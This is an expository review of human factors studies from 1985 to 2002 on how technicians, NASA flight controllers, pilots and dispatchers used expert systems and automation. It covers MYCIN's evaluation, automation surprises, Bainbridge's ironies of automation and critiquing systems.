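# How people worked with expert systems and cockpit automation: evidence from space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation

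## The machines, the people who used them and the question researchers asked

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually in the form of rules, to diagnose a problem or recommend an action. In the 1980s, businesses and government agencies began to install these programs, and airlines took delivery of aircraft whose computers could fly most of a route. Technicians who had searched for faults themselves now typed readings into a program that searched for them, and pilots spent less of each flight flying by hand and more of it setting up and watching the computers. From the mid-1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) observed technicians, space flight controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, on the job or in realistic trials. They wanted to know whether people and machines solved problems together, or whether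 people went along with the machine until it failed and then had to do everything themselves.

Part of the dispute was about what to measure. David Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, objected that designers called an expert system effective if its answers were usually correct. Woods, a psychologist then at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center in Pittsburgh, pointed out that a person still had to gather the data, decide whether to believe the answer and take responsibility for the outcome. He thought a better test was how well the person and the program worked together, and whether they did better than either could alone. Such a pair is called a joint system. Its machine half, the machine agent, can be any program that carries out part of a task by its own logic, such as an expert system, an autopilot or a route planner. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*,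 traces this way of thinking to a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and Woods, and further back to European studies of human-machine systems in the decade before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

### How an expert system reaches a diagnosis

Diagnosis means finding the fault in a system from data that may be unreliable. The simplest design for a diagnostic program described in *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) has two parts. A memory holds the facts known so far. An inference method compares those facts with the rules and adds each new conclusion to the memory, where it can trigger further rules.

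Suppose a machine tool has overheated and shut down, and its expert system contains just three rules. (The example is invented, and real systems are far larger.)

1. If the coolant is hot and the tank is full, then the coolant is not circulating.
2. If the coolant is not circulating and the pump motor draws no current, then the pump has no power.
3. If the pump has no power and its fuse is intact, then the relay that switches the pump has failed.

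The technician starts a session, and the program prompts her for the coolant temperature and the tank level. She reads the gauges and types "hot" and "full". Both conditions of rule 1 now hold, so the program adds "coolant not circulating" to its memory. That conclusion meets one of the two conditions of rule 2, so the program prompts her for the other, the motor current. She clamps a meter round the cable and types in zero. The program concludes that the pump has no power and prompts her to check the fuse. The fuse is intact, so rule 3 applies and the screen displays the diagnosis, a failed relay. The diagnosis took four readings and three steps of inference.

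Many real rules are uncertain. Stefik and colleagues quote one from MYCIN, a medical program that helped choose antibiotics. The rule uses three findings about an infection to conclude, with a strength of 0.7 out of 1, that the organism belongs to a particular group of bacteria. MYCIN recorded the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then combined the two to calculate how much confidence to place in it.

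Now suppose that the relay is fine and the wire between the relay and the pump has snapped. All four readings are the same as before, so the program reaches the same diagnosis. The technician fits a new relay, but the pump still does not run, and the program cannot help further because none of its rules cover the wire. This is brittleness, a machine's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not foresee. Diagnostic programs are prone to it because, as Stefik and colleagues note, one fault can mask another, faults can come and go, and the test equipment can itself be broken. The simplest design works only if the data and the rules are reliable, nothing changes during the session and there are few possible answers, and most real tasks do not meet those conditions.

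A technician who had been thinking about the pump all along might be more likely to suspect the wire than one who had only been supplying readings. The typical session gave the technician little reason to do more than supply readings. In the pattern Woods described, the user started the session, the program controlled data gathering and presented a solution, and the user could ask for a justification before accepting or overriding it.

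### Pilots, flight controllers and dispatchers

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold a target that the pilot has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. A flight management system sends targets to the autopilot and the engine controls. The crew enters a route, and the computer calculates the path and speeds from stored navigation points and a model of the aircraft's performance. Pilots can combine these devices in many ways, and each combination puts the automation in a different mode, a setting that determines which target it follows and how it responds to an input. Some mode changes need no command at that moment. For example, when the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding level. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one, such as typing a password with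 caps lock on. An automation surprise is a broader category that covers any event in which the automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do what they expected.

Flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston look after a spacecraft from the ground. Each is responsible for a part of it, such as propulsion or electrical power, and watches the measurements that the craft radios down. When a value looks wrong, the controller has to work out what has failed, what else the failure will affect and what the crew should do. During a mission, teams work day and night in a hierarchy under a flight director, and they talk over voice loops, audio channels that many people can hear at once. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods (1999), who drew on more than 130 hours of observation in shuttle mission control, argued that the loops let controllers keep up with their colleagues'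 work without interrupting it. An expert system at a controller's console therefore joined a team that already had its own ways of catching and discussing faults. Unlike the technician's program, it could take its data straight from the spacecraft while the fault was still developing.

An airline dispatcher also works on the ground, planning flights and following them in the air. A flight plan sets the route and altitudes, which determine the weather an aircraft meets, the fuel it burns and when it arrives. Crews seldom fly the plan as written. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, list the reasons: storms that do not develop as forecast, congestion, closed runways, mechanical trouble and sick passengers. The dispatcher, the crew and air traffic control then have to agree on a change. A computer can calculate the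 fuel and flying time for a dozen detours faster than any of them, but a person still has to judge how far to trust the forecast and how much extra fuel a smoother ride is worth.

### Five ways to use a machine agent

People in all these jobs could use a machine agent in several ways. A driver heading to an airport with a navigation device has the same choices.

In **passive following**, the user follows the machine's instructions and accepts its answer without forming their own view of the problem. The driver makes each turn as the device announces it and usually arrives on time, but she could not say which side of the city she is on.

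**Checking and overriding** requires people to form their own judgment. Before setting off, the driver looks over the whole suggested route, sees that it crosses the town center on market day, and takes the ring road instead. She has to find this better route without the device's help.

With **steering**, the user changes the goal or the limits, and the machine continues with the change. The driver sets the device to avoid the town center, and it calculates another route. The new route draws on both her knowledge of the market and the device's road data.

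Some devices have no such setting. The driver can then enter a hotel on the ring road as a false destination and change it to the airport once she has passed the hotel. This is **working around** the machine, because she keeps it running but gets the result she wants by a trick its designers did not intend. Ignoring the directions but keeping the device on to see the estimated arrival time would count too.

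In **takeover**, the user stops using the machine agent and does the whole task by hand. The driver switches the device off and follows the road signs.

The boundaries are not sharp. For example, a driver who overrides the device at every junction has effectively taken over. But the distinctions help define cooperative use, in which the user and the machine agent both contribute to the solution and the user can correct or steer the machine without abandoning it. Steering is the clearest example. Checking counts when it improves the solution, but much less when the user only accepts or rejects the machine's answer. According to Woods, the typical expert system let users do no more than accept or reject. Our technician could suspect the wire, but she could not enter her suspicion and have the program reason from it.

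Takeover is the hardest of the five to interpret. Suppose the driver comes round a bend and finds the road under water. The device has no information about the flood and still directs her straight ahead, so she rightly switches it off, turns round and finds her own way. On market day she may switch it off because she knows what is wrong with the route but has no way to enter that into the device, and can act on what she knows only by navigating herself. This takeover shows that she could not steer the machine, and she loses the traffic reports and the arrival time just as she enters unfamiliar streets. A single takeover can be both a sound rescue and a sign that the machine could not be steered. Even in the flood, she would have been better off if she could have marked the road as closed and received a new route.

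It also matters when the person gets involved. Woods quotes an account of an integrated-circuit designer who has a program lay out a chip, but the program leaves five wires unconnected. The designer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so has to rethink the entire layout to place the last five. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating an industrial process may expand the human operator's problems, because the usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who has only been watching then has to step in when the process is most difficult.

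Counting takeovers is therefore of little use unless one also knows what the person understood beforehand, whether the machine offered any way to redirect it, and how things turned out. This is why researchers in this field recorded how people reached an answer as well as the answer itself. In the flight planning project, for example, Smith and McCoy (*Enroute Flight Planning*, 1991) videotaped pilots and dispatchers thinking aloud while the computer logged every action and its time.

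### Who did the studies, 1985 to 2002

The earliest paper is a 1985 article from Westinghouse, in which Woods reasoned about a hypothetical program and reported no experiment. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied real users, technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in electro-mechanical equipment.

By 1991 Woods had moved to Ohio State University, and much of the later work came from there with NASA's support. That September, NASA's Johnson Space Center published Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues' *Making intelligent systems team players* (1991), which presented the first results of a multi-year project. The project examined NASA's own fault management programs and drew advice for designers from them. Four of the paper's seven authors, including Woods, were at Ohio State. The others were at Johnson, the research corporation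 MITRE and Northwestern University.

NASA's Ames Research Center in California sponsored the flight planning project, which Philip Smith ran at Ohio State with Elaine McCoy, an aviation specialist at other universities. In their December 1991 progress report, they planned to test 30 pilots and 30 dispatchers, each randomly assigned to one of three versions of a route planner. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reported the dispatcher study, which ended with 27 people. The pilot study included all 30 planned participants and appeared in the journal *Human Factors* in 1994.

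Over the same years, Nadine Sarter and Woods studied how airline pilots handled flight management systems. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses mode errors and other cockpit problems alongside cases from operating rooms and the Apollo 13 mission. The last work in the series, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), proposes two remedies for designers. The first is observability, or how well users can see what a machine agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. The second is directability, or how easily users can redirect the agent while it keeps working.

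Some of the same people worked on several of these studies. Woods co-wrote the troubleshooting, space and cockpit studies. The flight planning experiment was Charles Layton's doctoral work, and Woods sat on his dissertation committee. Leila Johannesen worked on both the 1991 space report and *Behind Human Error*. By 1996 the flight planning and cockpit researchers were writing together, and Woods and Sarter co-wrote *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* with Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996).

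The four settings were not studied by unconnected teams, so any agreement among the findings is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Woods had also written about the dangers of a passive user and an unsteerable machine before the study of technicians appeared, and researchers who expect a pattern may find it more readily in a transcript. Woods and colleagues concede that researchers have goals that "influence what they see". The flight planning experiment was less exposed to this bias because people were randomly assigned to designs and their choices of route were counted. Its leaders, Smith and McCoy, also questioned advice popular among critics of automation. They wrote that telling designers to keep the person "in the loop" was of very limited value, because pilots and dispatchers make mistakes too.

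## The case for a machine that solves the problem and a person who checks it

Smith and McCoy pointed out that people make mistakes too, and the builders of expert systems started from that fact. They wanted the program to solve the problem and the person to supply information, check the answer and act on it.

The argument for these systems began with a shortage of experts. *Are Maintenance Expert Systems Practical Now* (Waldes, Lustgarten and Stolfo, 1985) described telephone companies with too few specialists to keep up with their fault reports, and computer centers short of skilled operators. *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance* (Richardson, Keller and colleagues, 1985), a report for the US Air Force, reported that senior technicians were leaving the armed forces and that nobody had a systematic way to record what they knew.

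The builders believed they could turn much of this knowledge into rules, including the rules of thumb that Waldes and colleagues called the "black art" of the trade. An employer could then give the rules to less skilled staff everywhere, and update one program instead of replacing outdated manuals. The program would also be more consistent than people. Once its rules covered a rare disease, for example, it would check for that disease in every case. Even a program that was sometimes wrong would raise average performance, as long as it was right more often than the people who would otherwise do the job.

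The user's job was to handle the remaining errors. The program REACTOR recommended procedures for nuclear accidents, but the operator carried them out. Its builders thought that, at least for the time being, a person should make the final decision when lives were at risk.

How much a program helps depends on how well its user judges its answers. Suppose technicians working alone find the right fault in 60 cases out of 100, and a program finds it in 80. If the technicians accept every answer, they go from 60 to 80. If they also correct half of the program's 20 wrong answers, they reach 90. But if they wrongly reject 10 of its 80 right answers too, they are back at 80. To do better than the program, technicians have to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, even though they are worse at finding faults than it is.

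### Testing MYCIN against specialists

MYCIN, the program that helped choose antibiotics, was one of the few expert systems whose builders formally tested its advice. Because a patient can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong drug, they used specialists' opinions to decide what counted as a right answer. In two early studies, each with 15 cases of bacteria in the blood, specialists approved of about 75% of the program's advice. The builders had hoped for 90%. But as they explained in *The Problem of Evaluation*, the specialists knew they were assessing a computer, and nobody knew what score a human expert would get.

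A third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford University. MYCIN and the eight people all had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism responsible. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

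| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
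| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only 52 acceptable ratings to 50. This is good evidence that the program chose about as well as specialists, but ten cases are too few to show that it chose better. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism while using few drugs. The hospital's own doctors covered them all too, but in six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

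The judges' ratings also supported the builders' point about inconsistent experts. A later analysis of the same data found that two judges would disagree roughly four times in ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. In 22 instances, the same judge gave different ratings to identical drug choices for the same patient, perhaps because some judges considered doses despite instructions to ignore them. Given this inconsistency, an approval rate of 75% looked respectable and the original target of 90% looked unrealistic.

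The study did not test a doctor using MYCIN. Someone had already examined the patients and summarized the findings, and nobody had to decide whether to follow the program's advice. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the program's effect on patient care was still an open question. Their results are evidence that a program can match specialists, but they do not show how well a user would catch its mistakes.

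### ACE and DELTA

Maintenance programs were used more in everyday work. AT&T Bell Laboratories built ACE (Automated Cable Expertise) to find telephone cables that needed preventive repairs. Miller, Copp and colleagues explain in *The ACE (Automated Cable Expert) Experiment* that the laboratory wanted to demonstrate and evaluate what expert systems could do for cable maintenance. By 1985 AT&T was selling the program.

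ACE had about 200 rules and took its data from a database of fault reports, so no user had to type in readings. Each day it went through the new reports. If a cable had no history of trouble, ACE recorded that the cable might soon need attention. If the cable had a history of persistent faults, ACE retrieved more detailed reports to work out whether preventive maintenance would help, what kind, and where. Under one rule, if many customers on neighboring lines had complained and most of the repairs had been at the terminal block, where wires connect, ACE looked for an address that the repairs had in common. ACE then emailed its conclusions to the staff concerned.

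General Electric's DELTA, by contrast, relied on a person in the repair shop. It was meant to help railroad staff repair diesel-electric locomotives without unnecessary tests. General Electric researchers Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson described it in Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of an October 1983 workshop. Its roughly 530 rules captured part of one senior field engineer's knowledge. About 330 dealt with diagnosis and repair, and the other 200 ran a help system.

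A session began with fixed questions about the locomotive's model, age and symptoms. From the answers, DELTA selected a set of possible faults and tried to prove or disprove each one by working backward from the fault to the facts that would establish it. It prompted the user for any fact it could not infer. The user could answer with a single keystroke, such as "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", or press "Why?" or "Help". The help system could display drawings of parts or play a repair sequence from a video disk. At the end, the program gave its diagnosis and specified the repair.

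Bonissone and Johnson reported promising results but gave no figures. General Electric had received the first field version in July 1983 and planned six months of trials to check the accuracy of the rules and the reliability of the hardware. Waldes and colleagues took the existence of such programs as proof that the technology was ready, and they predicted rapid growth. Stolfo, one of the group, had helped to develop ACE, so they were not neutral observers. They also didn't report how often ACE or DELTA was right, or what users did when it was wrong. They did mention a more informative kind of test, in which researchers were using simulated reactor accidents to compare operators' performance with and without REACTOR.

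### Acceptance and explanation

MYCIN's builders divided the development of an expert system into nine stages, with a formal test of the program's decisions fourth and a test of its acceptability to users fifth. With this order, if users rejected a program that had passed the test of its decisions, its builders could rule out bad advice and look for another cause, such as a tedious dialogue. Almost no expert system had gone through a formal test of acceptability.

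MYCIN never entered routine patient care. Its builders explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most physicians were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that were often already on another Stanford computer. When the machine was busy, a session could take half an hour or more. The program also controlled the order of the questions, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the right prompt to enter it. Woods regarded this kind of control as a flaw in how the work was shared, whereas MYCIN's builders discussed it as an inconvenience.

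The MYCIN team relied mainly on explanations to win acceptance for the program, although the explanation feature began as a tool for finding programming errors. Edward Shortliffe, who led much of the early work, added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was currently using. The team then had the program translate its rules into English. When MYCIN prompted for a finding, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that required it, and repeat the command to follow the reasoning up to the program's overall goal.

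Doctors said they wanted this arrangement. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second to last, at −0.45. However, 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. The survey also measured opinions, not behavior. The builders conceded that they would need a controlled study in a clinic to prove that explanations made a difference.

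Researchers expected explanations to win users' trust and help them find errors. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) also saw explanations as a way to examine the program's reasoning when something went wrong. Richardson and colleagues hoped that explanations would let technicians monitor an automated diagnosis and take over when necessary.

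An explanation can achieve the first aim without the second. The three-rule program for the overheated machine tool diagnosed a faulty relay when the fault was a snapped wire. If the technician asks for an explanation, she sees that the pump has no power, that the fuse is intact and that the rule therefore points to the relay. The display accurately records the program's reasoning but omits the wire, because no rule covers it. She can use the display to check the readings and the steps, but she has to think of the missing possibility herself. The orderly reasoning may also make the wrong answer more convincing.

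### The same argument in the cockpit

In aviation, the argument starts with routine errors. A pilot who flies by hand for hours gets tired and may drift off altitude or start a descent too late. An autopilot does not tire, and a flight management system can save fuel by updating the speed and descent path as the aircraft becomes lighter. The pilots still choose the route and watch the instruments, and they can disconnect the automation.

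Even when an aircraft with no mechanical fault has an accident, defenders of this arrangement can argue that the equipment did what the crew had set it to do, so the crew either chose the wrong setting or failed to monitor the result. On this view, the remedy is better training and stricter procedures. For instance, one pilot can enter a route change and the other can check it against the air traffic controller's instructions before they activate it. Airlines can also give every crew a new procedure much sooner than a redesigned cockpit. But this argument assumes that a well-trained crew can see what the automation is set to do and what will happen as a result.

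### What users would have to do

The argument holds only if users supply correct data, notice wrong answers and intervene in time. The builders did not expect perfect data. Yu and colleagues described a patient whose purple skin spots pointed to a particular form of meningitis. They wrote that even if the doctor had overlooked the spots, the patient's age and spinal fluid results would have led MYCIN to recommend treatment for that disease. But that safeguard works only if the rules can reach the answer from other data. In a fault search that depends on a single voltage reading, a technician who puts the probe on the wrong terminal can cause the program to look for the fault in the wrong part.

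There is less reason to expect users to notice wrong answers. The programs were most valuable to people who knew less than the experts who supplied the rules, and those people were the least likely to recognize an expert's mistake or a missing rule. They might still catch an error if it was obvious or if an explanation revealed a false reading.

The time available to intervene varies greatly between jobs. A technician who has fitted an unnecessary relay loses an hour and the price of the part, and can then reconsider the diagnosis. A crew descending toward high ground with the automation set wrongly may have less than a minute to notice, work out what it is doing and pull up.

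## The cases for a machine partner and for leaving the work with the person

The builders of expert systems left users to catch the program's mistakes. Critics doubted that users could do this well without helping to solve the problem, but disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted the machine to work through the problem with the user as a partner. Others wanted the person to produce the solution, while the machine did calculations or pointed out mistakes. Bainbridge gave the main reason for leaving the work with the person in a 1983 paper, and Woods set out the case for a partner in 1985.

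### An imaginary computer consultant

Woods based his argument on a hypothetical program that prompts the user for data, offers an answer and waits for the user to accept or reject it. He left readers to judge how many real programs resembled it. Its designers start by building a machine expert and leave the user to fill the gaps. The user serves as the interface between the program and the world, reading gauges and replacing parts because the program can't.

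The program also uses only the facts it prompts for, so a technician who notices a burning smell cannot enter it unless a prompt covers smells. Woods cited a proposal to make doctors more willing to use such programs by letting them enter facts they considered important, even if the program did not use those facts. Woods thought users' reluctance was very often a symptom of a flaw in the design, though designers tended to see it as a problem with the user.

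Woods also saw a problem in how this arrangement separated responsibility from authority. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist generally hands over both the decisions and the responsibility for them. The computer consultant takes over the problem solving, but the user still answers for the outcome. The user can in principle override the program, but a technician who does so and is wrong has to explain why she ignored the company's expert. If she follows it into the same mistake, she has an excuse. Woods expected some users to stop overriding the machine altogether and others to reject everything it said, perhaps by finding grounds to call it unreliable. He cited earlier reports of this double bind from simpler decision aids and automated industrial control.

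Explanations might have helped users judge the answers, but Woods had seen commercial pressure against providing them. Some developers worried that competitors could learn a program's rules from a series of explanations. Others feared that good explanations would make technicians skilled enough to leave and compete with their employer.

### When checking makes the result worse

In 1985, researchers knew very little about how well people tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. A calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. The user catches 5 of its 10 errors, and whenever she rejects an answer, right or wrong, she has a 70% chance of solving the case herself. The total number of cases solved correctly depends on how many right answers she rejects by mistake.

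| What the user does | Right answers she accepts | Cases she solves herself | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 5 wrong answers and 9 right ones | 81 | 70% of 14 = 9.8 | 90.8 |
| Rejects 5 wrong answers and 18 right ones | 72 | 70% of 23 = 16.1 | 88.1 |
| Rejects every answer | 0 | 70% of 100 = 70 | 70 |

Careful checking adds less than one correct case in a hundred, and slightly worse checking makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone. If the person solves 70% of the cases she rejects, each error she catches adds an average of 0.7 of a correct case, and each good answer she rejects loses 0.3. After catching five errors, she can reject up to 11 good answers and still leave the pair ahead of the machine alone. If she could solve only 40% of the rejected cases, her limit would be 3. The builders intended these programs for less skilled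 staff, who therefore had the least room for mistaken rejections. Even these figures may be too favorable, because cases the machine gets wrong may also be harder than average for the person.

Woods described the user's performance with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion is how much evidence she needs before she rejects an answer. With a stricter criterion, she rejects fewer right answers but accepts more wrong ones. Only greater sensitivity reduces both kinds of error, and telling her to "be more careful" does not increase it.

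The machine's answer may itself be unclear. Many programs listed several diagnoses with a confidence score for each. A diagnosis scored 0.8 might only rank above one scored 0.4, but users could easily think it was twice as likely.

Woods drew on mathematical models of a machine and a person who make decisions one after the other. In these models, the pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending on how readily the machine raised an alarm and how busy the person was. He concluded that users should weigh the machine's output with other evidence. Bainbridge had mentioned an experiment in which pairing a person with a machine also hurt performance. In a 1980 conference talk, A. R. Ephrath reported that operators did worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge gave no figures, so the result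 shows only that such a loss can happen.

### What good human advisers do

Woods looked for a better model of advice in two 1980 papers by J. L. Alty and M. J. Coombs, which studied people who advised university computer users. By Woods's account, the adviser controlled the unsatisfactory sessions, asking for particular facts, thinking about them and offering a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one that had brought the user there. For instance, a user might learn how to split a file that was too big to print when she needed a summary of its contents.

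In the more successful sessions, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control while they worked out which facts mattered and what the problem was, and each ventured into the other's field. Woods found the unsatisfactory sessions strikingly similar to his computer consultant. But the users in the successful sessions were experienced, and their knowledge may explain the results just as well as the shared control does.

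Other studies also found that people wanted a say in the solution. *An overview of on-line assistance* (Wasson and Akselsen, 1992) describes research by Alison Kidd, who observed people consulting human experts about faults. Those seeking help tried to negotiate the remedy, and many brought one of their own for the expert to evaluate. Yet they generally accepted the expert's diagnosis and cared less about the reasoning behind it. This supports a partnership in choosing the remedy, but suggests that people may passively accept someone else's diagnosis.

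A partner can help a person redefine a problem as well as solve it. In *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, Fischer and Reeves recorded conversations between sales staff and customers at a hardware store in Boulder, Colorado, that stocked more than 350,000 different items. One customer wanted heaters for a downstairs hallway. The salesperson asked about the ceiling height, and they settled on two heaters. Then the customer mentioned that the hallway got cold because of an open staircase at one end. The problem was now keeping heat in rather than producing it, and the salesperson asked where the stairs led and suggested a door across them, or a ceiling fan to blow the warm air back down.

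A program with fixed questions about room size could have recommended suitable heaters without identifying the real problem. The customer knew about the stairs and the salesperson knew what could be done about them, so neither was likely to reach this solution alone. But Fischer and Reeves chose the store for its reputation and profits, and they did not compare styles of advice. Their recordings show how shared problem solving can work, but not how often it works better than a quick recommendation.

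Woods concluded from such evidence that a good adviser has to answer the user's questions during the work, such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have and what must be in place first. In the case of the overheated machine tool, the technician could enter "suppose the relay is good" and see which readings still needed an explanation. She would remain in charge and use the program as she would a member of her staff. Woods thought the typical design wrongly assumed that the user was incompetent. He believed that the person and the machine usually had partial, overlapping knowledge and could do better together than either could alone.

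### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators of industrial processes. Designers who considered operators unreliable tried to remove them, but left them any task that nobody knew how to automate. Usually the operators had to watch the automation and take over if it failed. She argued that this arrangement weakened the abilities it depended on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, which engineers use to control human variability even though few of these measures would work without that variability.

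An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Because physical skills fade without practice, an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. If the output then swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the process or clumsy control.

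Knowledge fades in a similar way, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to do this.

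Monitoring a system is harder than it appears. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

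Bainbridge's strongest objection applies to diagnosis as well as control. A computer can weigh more factors than the person watching it, and weigh them faster, so the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if an employer installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, that same judgment is a poor test of the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She thought following a computer's advice was little better, because people get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than when they work out the actions themselves.

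At one automated plant she knew of, operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill, which assures operators that they can take over if they have to. The number of takeovers at that plant would therefore have been a poor measure of how often the automation failed.

Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. If engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. In other cases, operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also discussed how computers could support people's decisions, such as by checking the effects of an action without dictating how to achieve them.

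The experiments she reviewed did not consistently favor manual work. In one comparison, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots dealing with abnormal conditions outside the aircraft reported planning less deeply when the autopilot was on. During emergencies with the aircraft itself, they reported more planning with it on, perhaps because it freed them to think. People therefore need to practice the thinking they will have to do in a crisis, and hand control can leave them too busy for it.

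### Programs that criticize the user's answer

With a critiquing system, the user works out an answer first. An expert system takes in a problem and produces an answer, but a critiquing system takes in both the problem and the user's answer and comments on that answer, as Irandoust (2006) explains in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defense research agency. The user can then revise the answer or keep it.

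Wasson and Akselsen describe two early help programs that worked similarly. WIZARD had a catalog of inefficient ways to use a computer's operating system. If someone copied a file under a new name and then deleted the original, WIZARD suggested the rename command, which does both at once. ACTIVIST, from Gerhard Fischer's research group, monitored people's use of a text editor. It identified what a user was trying to do, such as delete the next word, and compared the user's method with the best one. This comparison required ACTIVIST to have good solutions of its own, whereas WIZARD needed only a list of known mistakes.

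Similar programs appeared in medicine around the same time. Woods cited a 1983 program called ATTENDING, which criticized a physician's plan for managing a patient. He also cited a paper from the same year, co-written by Edward Shortliffe of the MYCIN team, on adapting an existing consultation program to criticize its users' plans. Criticism suited the people in Kidd's study who had arrived with their own remedies.

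Irandoust describes two weaknesses of expert systems that critiquing could avoid. First, an expert system needs a clearly specified problem and has to supply a complete solution, so it suits few open-ended tasks. A critiquing system can be useful with less knowledge. For example, a system that cannot design a kitchen could still warn that a plan puts the stove under a window. Second, users of an expert system have to accept or reject a solution they did not help produce and may not fully understand. A critiquing system instead comments on reasoning the user has just done.

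Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested medical technologists on four antibody identification cases. Those who used a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those who worked without help. Because the comparison group had no program, the experiment does not show whether a critiquing system works better than one that gives its own answer or one that shares the whole task.

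Critiquing systems can also fail in situations their designers did not foresee. If a wire has snapped and the program has no rule about wires, it may flag a technician's correct diagnosis as an error. If she wrongly blames the relay, it may display no warning, and she could take that as approval. The technician must also be able to produce a diagnosis worth criticizing, so this approach is less useful to an employer who is short of experts.

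*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of system for pilots. One recommends a decision in an emergency, and the pilot has to reason backward from it. The other helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, including when nothing is wrong, and makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing them.

### What each side would expect when the machine is wrong

On both views, accepting or rejecting a finished answer is a poor job for a person, and an explanation at the end comes too late to make it a good one. In both, the machine also does useful work, such as calculating consequences and warning about overlooked conditions. Woods recommended both critiquing and displays that let people explore a problem directly as routes to a joint system. Fischer worked on critiquing systems and also studied shared problem solving in a hardware store.

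The two cases differ on how much of the solution the machine should contribute, and when. A machine partner can suggest possibilities from the start and help to define the problem. On the view that the work should stay with the person, even a good suggestion may do harm if it comes before the person has formed an opinion. Woods saw this danger too, and asked whether a machine's answer would lead people to consider more alternatives or fewer. But he questioned the obvious safeguard, which is for the user to solve the whole problem alone and then compare answers. The person and the machine then do the same work, when they might do better together if each contributed something different.

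Suppose the program again blames the relay when the wire has snapped. Supporters of either view would expect a technician who can only answer prompts to accept the diagnosis until the new relay fails to help, and then start again by herself. The study of technicians tested a situation much like this.

Supporters of a partnership would expect a better result if she could see which readings the diagnosis was based on and enter her doubts. She might then notice that nobody had measured the voltage at the pump end of the wire. The program could help her compare explanations even if she had to supply the right one herself. Woods's later advice to make machines observable and directable reflects the same expectation.

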